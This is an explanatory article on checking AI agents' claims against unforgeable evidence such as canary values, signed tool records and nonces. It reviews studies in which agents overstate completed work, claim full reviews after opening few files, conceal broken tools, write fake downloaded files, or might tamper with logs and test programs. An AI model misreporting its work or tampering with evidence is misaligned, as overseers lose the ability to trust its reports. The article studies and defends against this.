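# Canary values and unforgeable artifacts as proof of what an AI agent did

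## What an agent's action leaves behind, and who writes it

An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it, which together act by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. When an agent finishes a task, it normally writes a short account of what it did. The person who set the task often reads only this self-report. The model can write it equally well whether or not it did the work, and researchers find such reports wrong often enough to matter.

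A verifier, the person or program that decides whether a claimed action took place, can instead check what the action left behind. An artifact is anything an action leaves that someone can check, such as a file, a status code, a log entry, or a signature. It is unforgeable if the model could not have produced it by writing alone. One simple way to get such evidence is to plant a canary value, which is a random value placed somewhere such as a file. If the value later appears somewhere else, that shows that something reached the file. Most methods for getting such evidence are older than language models and come from security engineering and auditing.

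Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and then run the repository's 412 tests. A few minutes later, the agent replies, "All 412 tests pass."

### One tool call from start to finish

The software around the model is the harness (also called a scaffold or runtime). It passes messages between the model and the tools, and usually records the run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model only emits structured requests and other code carries them out. Amazon Web Services documents the same split for the models it hosts.

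The test run starts as a text request. The harness sends the model the developer's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool, here the shell, and its arguments, here the command that starts the tests. The harness saves this request in the transcript, its record of the messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one run of the agent. The company that serves the model may hold a second copy. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator of the harness cannot change that copy. Either copy shows that the model asked for a test run, but not that the tests ran, since a permission rule may have blocked the command or the test program may not have been installed.

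Next the harness executes the request. For shell commands, according to Anthropic, the developer's application runs the command in a session that it owns. The operating system starts a process and, when the process ends, returns an exit code, which by convention is zero for success. The model writes none of this. But an ordinary machine keeps no lasting log of every process unless an administrator turns one on, so most of the surviving record is what the harness saved. Other tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution tools, run on the provider's servers, so the provider produces the result and the developer's application only receives it.

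The traces a tool leaves depend heavily on what it does. An email passes through a mail server, whose operator may keep a log that the agent can't reach. A test run mostly reads files, which leaves almost no trace in them. It also prints to the console and may write a results file, usually in the working directory. That directory is the one place where an agent's commands can almost always write, so a later command can overwrite anything the tests left there.

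The harness then puts the test output in a message and sends it to the model with the conversation so far. The model gets no other information about the run, and the message may differ from what the tests printed. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, a very large shell output reaches the model as a file path and a preview. Operators can also attach scripts, called hooks, that insert text next to a tool's result. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Hooks*, a third-party guide, hooks have also been able to replace the output of any tool since May 2026. Test programs usually print their totals last, so a preview taken from the top of a long output can omit the one line the developer cares about.

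Finally, the model either requests another tool or writes its closing message, which ends the loop. The basic loop does not compare that message with the tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

That leaves the transcript, which most people would turn to in a dispute. It has several authors. Dai and colleagues sort the material that a reader of a run might cite into the agent's own narration, tool output that the harness filed, and anything that a party outside the harness wrote. A sentence such as "I ran the full suite and it is green" is still narration even when it appears in an official-looking log. The tool output next to it is better evidence, but it depends on the harness having filed it correctly,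 and in most deployments nobody else keeps a record to compare it with.

Claude Code, for example, stores its transcripts unencrypted on the user's own disk, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and deletes them after 30 days by default. It has a sandbox, off by default, that would keep the agent's shell commands from changing the transcript. Unless configured otherwise, the sandbox lets those commands write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds. Without it, a command that gets past the permission prompts runs with the user's own access, which normally includes the transcript. An operator can have every batch of entries copied to outside storage, but Anthropic describes the copying as best-effort. The harness writes to the local disk first, then tries the outside store up to three times, and if every try fails it drops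 the batch and continues. The copy would help against someone who edits the local file afterwards, but not against a harness that recorded the wrong thing, since the same harness writes both.

### What "all 412 tests pass" claims

The reply contains several claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

- The test command ran. The model may have written the sentence without requesting any run.
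- It ran on this version of the code. If the agent ran the tests and then edited one more file, the result belongs to code that no longer exists.
- The run included all the tests. A filter on the command line or a few skip markers can bring the count down to 409, and the console will still report success.
- The result was as stated. Perhaps 411 passed and one failed.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) breaks down an assistant's sentence, "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline", in the same way. The assistant may never have called the email service, the service may have returned a different number, or the model may have guessed "about the deadline" from the text of the messages.

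Claims like these fall into four kinds, and each kind asks something different of the evidence.

| Kind of claim | In the example | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| "I did X" | The agent ran the tests after its last edit | One trace that only such a run could have left |
| "I covered all of Y" | The run included all 412 | A list of the 412 from another source, and a trace of each |
| "The result was Z" | Every test passed | The output, tied to that run and that version of the code |
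| "I did not do W" | The agent did not weaken or delete tests to get there | A record in which W would have shown up |

The developer's agent never made the claim in the last row, but the developer assumes it is true. If it is false, the reply is of little use.

Negative claims are much harder to support than other claims. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the financial auditing standard ISA 315, which separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). The claim "I did X" needs only occurrence, but "I did not do W" needs completeness. Zhao and colleagues prove this in a simple model where the audited party writes its own log and can omit events. They compare a history in which the agent never did W with one that is the same except that the agent did W once and left it out of the log. Both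 histories produce the same log, so a rule based only on the log must give the same verdict for both, and the verdict "the agent did not do W" would be wrong for the second. Signing the log doesn't solve this, because a signature covers only the entries in the log.

Refuting the claim is easier because a single authentic entry that shows W is enough. Some negative claims are really about the current state of things. To learn whether the test files still match the originals, a verifier can compare the two sets without using the log. However, this comparison would not detect an agent that weakened a test, ran the suite and then restored the test.

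"No emails matched your search" also sounds negative, but it describes the result of a search. A record showing that the search returned three messages would refute it. Basu calls this error a false absence. "I sent no emails" is a real negative because it is about an action that didn't happen, and no record of a search could support it.

Records of an agent's actions also do not necessarily establish the conclusions drawn from them. In Basu's example, "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference. Records can establish that Alice's emails exist and what they contain, but whether she is worried remains a matter of judgement. Similarly, a flawless record of 412 passing tests does not establish that the bug is gone.

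### Three ways a report goes wrong

A false report can be an honest error, which matches what reached the model but not what happened. The harness may have cut off the output before the failures, or the tests may have passed an hour earlier, before two more edits. Long sessions can also cause such errors, because Claude Code replaces earlier turns with a summary when the conversation outgrows what the model can take in. Anthropic warns that this compaction can lose important details. In one of its illustrations, a session with 503 stored entries comes back as 18 messages when resumed. A model reporting in the afternoon on a morning test run may have only one sentence about it to work from.

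In fabrication, the model writes "all 412 tests pass" after running nothing or seeing failures, but it cannot change what anyone else recorded. Basu's system targets this case. The harness holds the records and the secret key that protects them, and the model can only write prose, so an invented tool call has no matching record. Even a plain transcript is good evidence against this kind of fabrication, if somebody reads it. The check does not depend on what was going on inside the model.

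An agent can tamper with evidence it can reach. With a shell, it can overwrite the results file or rewrite a failing test so that the test always passes. It can also put a fake test program with the real one's name where the shell will find it first, and have the fake print "412 passed" and return exit code zero. Every line of the transcript would then be accurate, because the harness did run a command of that name and did receive that output. The harness, which is part of the agent, may also falsify the record. Dai and colleagues treat it as the adversary, which can omit or change entries or add events that never happened. A developer who runs a harness on a personal laptop has little reason to fear this, but a customer who receives a vendor's logs after an incident has more.

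An agent's permissions determine whether it can tamper with records or only fabricate claims, so the same model may be able to tamper on one machine but not on another that is configured differently. Evidence that is reliable in one case may not be in another. Each mechanism, from planted values to hardware attestation, therefore has to be judged separately against honest error, fabrication and tampering. For example, checking a log can immediately expose a made-up test run, but the log may be worthless if the agent can edit it.

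### Hashes, keys and nonces

Several of these mechanisms rely on a few standard tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes unpredictably when the data change. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two matching hashes show that two files are the same, but they don't show who made the files, because anyone can compute a hash.

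A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only holders of a shared secret key can compute or check. In Basu's system, the harness computes a MAC for each tool call from the call's name, its time, and hashes of its input and output, using a key that the model never receives. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, which limits its use for convincing outsiders.

A digital signature removes that limit by using two keys. Only the holder of the private key can make the tag, but anyone with the public key can check it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a system that signs a record of each tool call this way and has no function for signing the model's own narration. Like a MAC, a signature shows which key made the tag and that the content has not changed since, but not that the content is true. An agent whose shell can read the private key can sign anything.

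A nonce is a random value used once, so that an old answer cannot pass for a new one. Suppose the developer's verifier generates the value 7c1e90b4 and requires a signed test result that contains it. Yesterday's result may have a valid signature and the words "412 passed", but the verifier rejects it because it does not contain 7c1e90b4.

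## How often agents' own reports are wrong

Published estimates of how often agents misreport their own work range from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts as a false report and which runs it includes in the denominator.

The problem predates the current models. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case of a model claiming actions it never took. According to the paper, OpenAI later traced o3's false claims to graders in training that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

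### Claims to have read everything

OverclaimBench, a test Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, measures one kind of overclaim, in which an agent reports work that the record shows it did not do. The agent receives a folder of files and a request for a one-page brief. In three of the five scenarios, the folder holds code: a billing service to audit for security (100 files), an infrastructure configuration to review (100 files), and a payments service to clear for release or hold back (221 files). The other two tasks are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next sprint from 519 backlog documents.

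The tools work, no file is missing, and the prompts put no pressure on the agent, though they include a request to report how it scoped its review. Each folder fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The largest folder fills 76% of the smallest window among the proprietary models. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line harnesses, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. There were 1,140 runs in total, 20 for each model in each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three code reviews.

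To decide whether an agent read a file, Smyth and colleagues list the lines that appear in no other file in the folder. The file counts as "touched" if any of those lines appears in the output of a tool call by the main agent or a subagent (a helper to which the main agent delegates part of the work). A search that happens to return one such line is therefore enough, though a filename in a directory listing is not. The rule is generous, because in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agents read less than half of the lines.

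Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted those runs by what the agent disclosed in its final message and saved report.

| Outcome of the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 (32.1%) | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Files untouched, gap disclosed | 152 (13.3%) | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Files untouched, gap not mentioned | 213 (18.7%) | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
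| Files untouched, full review claimed | 409 (35.9%) | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two rows misleading. Together, those rows make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

OverclaimBench checks whether a report is false by comparing the agent's claim with the list of files whose content reached the model. Calling the report a lie would also require showing that the agent knew better. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening one. That report is false whether the model lost track of its work or had learned in training that complete-sounding reports score well, and regardless of the quality of the brief. The rate of false reports combines honest errors with fabrications, so developers can't use it to determine which is more common.

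The omission row still depends on some judgment. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in a run where it never opened 85 of them. Every number in its statement was true, but a model can compile a file without seeing its contents. If readers consider this loose wording and exclude the row, explicit false claims still appear in 52.8% of incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues had the judge repeat each of the 774 verdicts eight times, and 91.1% came out the same every time. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim.

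Each scenario contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response action is switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, though that ratio is rough because it pools scenarios of unequal difficulty. They missed more mostly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew there was something left to check. Their miss rate was high partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the errors are hard to spot.

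In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs of six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half. With subagents, agents read more and found more of the defects, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But incomplete reviews were less likely to be labelled as incomplete, and the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user would still be better off with subagents, since the total number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183.

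These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that has to change one function and run one test presumably overclaims less often. The researchers keep the folders private to prevent future models from training on them, so outsiders need approval to repeat the exact test.

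### Reports from real development work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) used a more ordinary sample from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents in their own repositories. The researchers sampled sessions at random and took one report from each, for a final set of 435. One author checked the claims against the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), including 57 reports with three or more.

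A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if it asserted something specific that went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. This standard is broader than OverclaimBench's because it also covers wrong technical explanations and claims that might be true but that the agent had no basis for. Where evidence was missing, the annotators left the claim unresolved but kept its report in the 435, so the true share could be higher. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to have their sessions logged, so Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% only as a description of their sample.

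To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they examined a separate set, made up of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded were wrong. These fell into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

| Category | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a branch that the pull request did not track |
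| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean"; a later check found an error |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed missing sound on one audio component, though none of its observations singled that component out |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported its fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of an older version |

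In all four examples the agent did real work but reported more than it had done. Such errors are hard to catch with a quick look at the artifacts, since the 225 tests did pass and the older version was healthy. The set is biased because it contains only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, which excludes invented actions that nobody questioned. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

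Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which automates the comparison. It prompts the language model GPT-6 Astra with the full report, the record of everything before it, and checks based on the four categories. The model picks out the checkable claims, labels each one faithful or unfaithful, and gives the evidence. The baseline gives the same model the same records and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

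The test compared FaithDetector with the baseline on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the faithful and unfaithful classes. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm). FaithDetector reached 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. The results for unfaithful claims are more useful to a verifier. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of them, compared with 59.71% for the baseline, and about one in eleven of its alarms was false. Some false alarms came from excessive strictness. For example, FaithDetector rejected a claim that an install command had created a certain file, because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

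Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators and the detector may make the same mistakes. FaithDetector also relies on the harness's record being true, so it can detect honest errors and fabrication but not tampering with that record.

However, a language model can be a poor verifier even with access to the log. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the logs supported claims in SWE-chat reports. It classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported, which is close to Yang and colleagues' figure, but theirs counts reports rather than claims. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged 99 of the claims by hand, they found support for 36%, while the model had accepted 67%. Agreement was too poor for the 35.3% figure to support any conclusion, and they draw none from it.

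In one hand-checked case, the agent reported "All tests pass", the same claim the developer in the running example received. The log held twelve actions. The only commands among them were text searches through the test files, and none ran the tests.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mainly studied how much of an agent's work its report mentions. Across the sessions with both a report and a log, the average report referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 used only the report to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, its average F1 was 0.20. A report can omit most actions and still be accurate. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. But a developer who reads only the report won't learn about most of what the agent did.

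They also compared the reports with the plans the agents had announced beforehand. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. Writing LCS for the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in order, they define how far the agent departed from its plan as

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

and how much closer the report is to the plan than to the log as

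Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but only reads and writes, and then reports doing all three. Div is 1/3, because one of the three planned steps is missing from the log. Rep is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because the report matches the plan completely (1) but the log only in part (2/3).

Across 2,327 sessions, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). This would be consistent with agents reporting what they meant to do. But part of the correlation follows from how the measures are defined. When Div is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report can't share more with the plan than with the log, and Rep can't be positive. The finding is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the correlation implies. Sorting actions into six types is also too coarse to show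 whether the tests a report mentions are the ones the agent ran.

### Failures that agents leave out

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested agents on tasks they could not complete, unlike those in OverclaimBench. The researchers wrote 200 simple tasks of reading, searching and downloading, then broke a tool or removed a file so that the agent could not do what the user had asked, and an honest agent only had to mention the problem.

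They call the alternative "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their superiors, but their definition makes no reference to motive. Let Φ be 1 if the goal g appears to have been met and 0 if not. Deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where R is the final report and τ is the record of what happened. In other words, the report shows success and the record shows failure. Any disclosure counted as honest, even a hint inside a made-up file that its content was synthetic. GPT-5 served as the judge for the eleven models, most of them from 2025.

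| What stood in the agent's way | Runs that concealed it (average) | Runs with an undisclosed fake file |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% | – |
| The file lacked the needed information | 76.4% | – |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one sat next to it | 53.6% | – |
| There was no download tool | 72.1% | 22.3% |
| The document to download did not exist | 60.7% | 45.0% |

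In the third row, concealment means that the agent answered from the other file without telling the user. The fake files matter most for a verifier. An agent asked to download a policy report that does not exist may write one itself, save it under the requested name and then analyse it. A check that the file exists would pass, but the file is not evidence of a download because the model wrote it.

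The user's instructions explain some of the concealment. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one choice from a list, with no obvious place to mention a broken tool. Removing that requirement cut the concealment rate from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two other models. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, though the three models still concealed the problem in 25% to 50% of runs. In slides for the conference, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested giving agents a tool for reporting failures. With it, concealment of a broken file reader fell from 92.5% to 25.0%, but concealment of a missing download tool fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%.

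OpenAI's training against false claims seems to have worked best on tasks similar to those used in the training. GPT-5 never concealed that a document did not exist, which Guo and colleagues think is probably due to that training. It often wrote a stand-in file but always labelled it as synthetic. But when its file reader was broken, it concealed the problem in 62.5% of runs. The later GPT-5.6 models did no better on OverclaimBench, where nothing was broken, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Teaching an agent to admit that a task was impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped early.

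### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, is a safety document published alongside the release. It includes a test of honesty in code summaries. Anthropic takes transcripts from earlier training runs in which something went wrong, such as a failing test or a feature that was never built, and the model being trained misled the user. It puts each transcript into the tested model's context as if it were that model's own work, and asks for a summary. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failure.

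Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's commentary on the card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card itself puts earlier Claude models above 50%, which broadly supports this difference. The card also reports that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, so the improvement came before Fable 5.

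On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled its user in 40 of 53 incomplete runs, or 75%. Both tests count only work with something wrong in it, so the denominators don't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the model has to notice different things in each test. In Anthropic's test, the failure is written in a short transcript, and the user has just asked about the state of the work. In OverclaimBench, nothing in the transcript marks a file that the agent never opened. To report the omission, the model would have to compare the list of files with everything it had read over a long session. Anthropic calls its tests of this kind simple "toy" evaluations and warns that they predict less about long tasks, where it thinks such failures are most likely. The 4.6% is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 usually mentions a failure written in its transcript, but a poor guide to how it reports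 unfinished work.

The card also reports that when a user asked for a tool that Mythos 5 did not have, the model avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases. In the other 13%, it led the user to believe that the tool had run. Anthropic built this test from prompts that an earlier model had failed, so it is harder than ordinary use. The card also gives a figure for everyday use inside the company, where Claude reported work as done or verified when it wasn't in 16 of 886 sampled uses (1.8%). In one of those cases, Claude described a rebuilt revenue workflow as "verified end-to-end" after running only static checks and simulations. The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it.

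That 1.8% is not comparable with Yang and colleagues' 37.24%. Anthropic had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems that a competent employee would have avoided, then grouped what it found. Nobody checked each claim against the record, so this method would find only blatant cases, and the figure is best read as a minimum.

Outsiders will also find it hard to track these numbers across successive models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six weeks later, includes tests for overconfidence and lazy investigation but lists no code-summary test. According to Smyth and colleagues, that card states that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them, the Claude 5 cards include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. All of these models now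 have successors.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice (cited in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The card gives little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse. The audit is separate from the code-summary test, but any honesty rate measured in a laboratory, including OverclaimBench's, is open to the same doubt.

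### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports take almost no extra work, because the agent writes one anyway and nobody has to plant a value, manage a key or keep a second log. They are also right more often than the headline rates suggest. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 62.76% of reports, and a report with one false claim usually also contains true ones. The precision and recall they give for FaithDetector imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful, so roughly four in five were faithful. That is good enough for deciding what to look at next, but not for deciding whether to release a payments service.

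A self-report can also contain information that no artifact shows. In one of the incomplete OverclaimBench runs, Claude Opus 5 explained that it had read about 100 files in full because they handled money or permissions, and had only searched the other 120 or so for particular flaws. A log would show which files it opened, but not why it chose them. The stated reason may not be the real one, and a verifier can't check it directly. Still, a developer can judge whether dividing the work that way was sensible.

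A report is most useful when it shows a verifier where to look. In the proof review, another Opus 5 run reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and identified 113 unread proofs in a named folder as the main gap, so the user could go straight to that folder. A specific claim helps even when it is false, because a verifier can refute "I read all 221 modules" with a single comparison with the transcript. Vague claims are harder to refute. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proofs after opening 21 of them, and it is unclear what record would contradict that.

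Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that a report state which version of the work it covers, how that work was checked and under what conditions, which record supports the claim, and what remains unchecked. They also warn against penalising only false claims, since an agent could avoid the penalty by claiming very little. For the developer with the 412 tests, a good closing message would include the exact command, the version of the code and the number of tests that ran. The agent could get any of these details wrong, but the developer could check each one against something other than the message.

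## When a value proves that an action took place

Suppose the agent's closing message includes "412 passed, exit code 0". To weigh that line, the developer can compare how often it would appear if the agent had run the tests with how often it would appear if the agent had not. For evidence E and action A, the likelihood ratio is

LR = P(E given A) / P(E given not A).

A ratio above 1 supports the action, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. Bayes' theorem combines the ratio with the prior, the probability the developer gave to the action before seeing the evidence. The calculation uses odds, so a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

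posterior odds = prior odds × LR.

Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 0.7 that the agent ran the tests, which is odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. An agent inventing a test run would also write "exit code 0", so the likelihood ratio for those words is near 1 and the probability stays near 0.7. If one real run in ten fails and the agent admits it, P(E given A) is 0.9, while an agent inventing a run would presumably always write success. The probability then falls slightly, to 0.68. An exit code that the harness recorded is different evidence. Agents do invent such details. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of developers' complaints, by Tang and colleagues, which included fabricated evidence as a category.

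The 0.7 is an illustration, and the right prior depends heavily on the setting. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment with four coding agents. The author's software could read the tool calls of two of them, Codex CLI and Claude Code. In all 288 steps by those two, the agent had run the tests before it wrote its closing message. A developer in that setting could start far above 0.7. The OverclaimBench results would justify starting much lower for a claim to have read every file in a large folder.

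### The chance of guessing

Better evidence has to be something that an agent would rarely produce without doing the work. A random value is the obvious candidate. A k-bit value has 2^k possibilities, and if the choice is uniformly random, a single guess is right with probability 1/2^k. An agent that makes q different guesses covers q of the possibilities. Repeated guesses cover nothing new, so the chance of success is at most

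q / 2^k.

The verifier's rules determine q. If the verifier reads one answer from a fixed place, q is 1. If it searches the whole transcript, every string counts as an attempt. The nonce 7c1e90b4 from the earlier example has eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, so a million attempts would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of matching it. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005) calculates the required length from the acceptable risk. Limiting an attacker with 500,000 tries to a 1-in-1,000 chance of success requires 500 million possible passwords, or about 29 bits. Making success a thousand times less likely takes about 10 more bits. At 128 bits, a million attempts have about a 2^−108 chance of success, which is small enough to ignore.

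An agent can quickly guess a predictable value if it can check its own guesses. If the verifier publishes the hash of the expected line, "412 passed", before the run, an agent with a shell could find the line in well under a second by hashing "1 passed", "2 passed" and so on until one matched. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of calls to language model services, warns of this weakness for predictable requests and recommends adding a random nonce.

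The bound also assumes that the value is uniformly random given the information available to the agent. Today's date has eight digits, but an agent that has the date needs only one guess. If it has only the year, there are 365 options, which is less than 9 bits. Eastlake and colleagues describe a generator that produces 128-bit keys from an 8-bit starting value, so an attacker who knows the generator has only 256 keys to try.

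The usual average measure of entropy can hide such weaknesses. Eastlake and colleagues describe another generator that returns zero half the time and a random 128-bit value otherwise. Its average entropy is 64 bits, yet an attacker who always guesses zero is right half the time. They recommend min-entropy instead, which depends only on the probability p of the likeliest value:

H = −log₂(p).

The min-entropy H here is 1 bit. NIST, the US standards institute, also uses min-entropy for random number generators. The guessing bound still holds for uneven choices if H replaces k, because no guess can succeed more often than p, the probability of the most likely value.

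Language models are poor sources of random values. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got the same 16-character string in 18 of them. Password-strength calculators rated a typical result at around 100 bits of entropy, but Irregular estimated about 27 bits from the character statistics, compared with 98 for a truly random password. The min-entropy is only about 1.5 bits, because an attacker who knew the most common string would guess correctly on the first try 36% of the time. If a verifier has a model invent its planted values, another copy of the model could therefore predict them. Using the operating system's random number generator avoids this problem.

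### Other ways to hold a value

An agent can also get a value without guessing it or doing the action. It may recall the value from training, compute it from other information, copy it from somewhere, or replay an old one.

Capture-the-flag exercises give some idea of how common these routes are. In these security puzzles, breaking into a system reveals a secret string, the flag, and most benchmarks count a correct flag as proof of the break-in. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, reviewed the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. Across the four benchmarks, only 62% to 87% of recovered flags followed an attack that appeared in the record.

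In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had computed it in 115 of those cases, recalled it in nine and guessed it in one. One flag had leaked from the material the agent was given, and one case remained unclear. A computed flag isn't evidence that the agent attacked anything, though computing it may well take skill.

Milner and colleagues also tried the shortcut of checking the command that first produced the flag for keywords. This check raised an alarm for 29.0% of unsupported flags and 28.2% of supported ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. The same command can come from honest analysis in one run and a lucky find in another, so they had to reconstruct the order of events.

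Researchers could measure how often a model recalls the flags by asking for them without giving it anything to attack. If the model named 10% of them, a correct flag would have an average ratio of at most 1 / 0.1, or 10, regardless of its length.

### What a token adds to the test run

Suppose the developer knows there are 412 tests but never told the agent. Assume that an agent that ran them would always report the correct count, and that one that didn't could guess it one time in 20, perhaps from the number of test files. The correct count then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds that the agent ran the tests from 2.33 to about 47, a probability of about 0.98.

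Now suppose a full test run prints a random 128-bit token, but an agent that skips the tests copies the token from somewhere 2% of the time. The chance of guessing the token is negligible, but the possibility of copying it limits the likelihood ratio to 1 / 0.02, or 50. The odds that the tests ran rise to about 117 to 1, a probability of about 0.99.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it without a test run | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the tests ran |
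|---|---|---|---|
| The words "exit code 0" | About 100% | About 1 | About 0.70 |
| The right test count | 5% | 20 | 0.979 |
| An 8-bit token, copied 2% of the time | 2.4% | 42 | 0.990 |
| A 128-bit token, copied 2% of the time | 2% | 50 | 0.992 |
| A 128-bit token, copied 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9996 |

A value's strength as proof is limited by the easiest way to get it without taking the action. Making the token harder to copy strengthens the proof much more than lengthening it from 8 bits to 128, which barely helps.

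Forensic scientists ran into the same limit with DNA. A laboratory can report a match for the wrong person either because two people share a profile or because somebody made an error, such as swapping samples, as the Philadelphia crime laboratory once did. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, write the ratio for a reported match as

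LR = 1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)),

where RMP is the probability of a coincidental match and FPP is the probability of a false positive from error. With a coincidental match at one in a billion and errors at one in 10,000, the ratio is about 10,000 instead of a billion. Courts insisted on sound estimates of the first number but not of the second. A verifier who boasts of a 128-bit token without knowing how often agents can copy it is making the same mistake.

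Thompson and colleagues also describe a "false positive fallacy", which here would mean concluding that the agent has a 98% probability of having run the tests because the token appears only 2% of the time when they haven't been run. This ignores the prior. If the developer had started with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.7, the same token would raise it only to about 0.85. In their DNA example, a suspect from a large database search starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, so with a false positive rate of 1 in 100, a reported match is genuine less than one time in ten.

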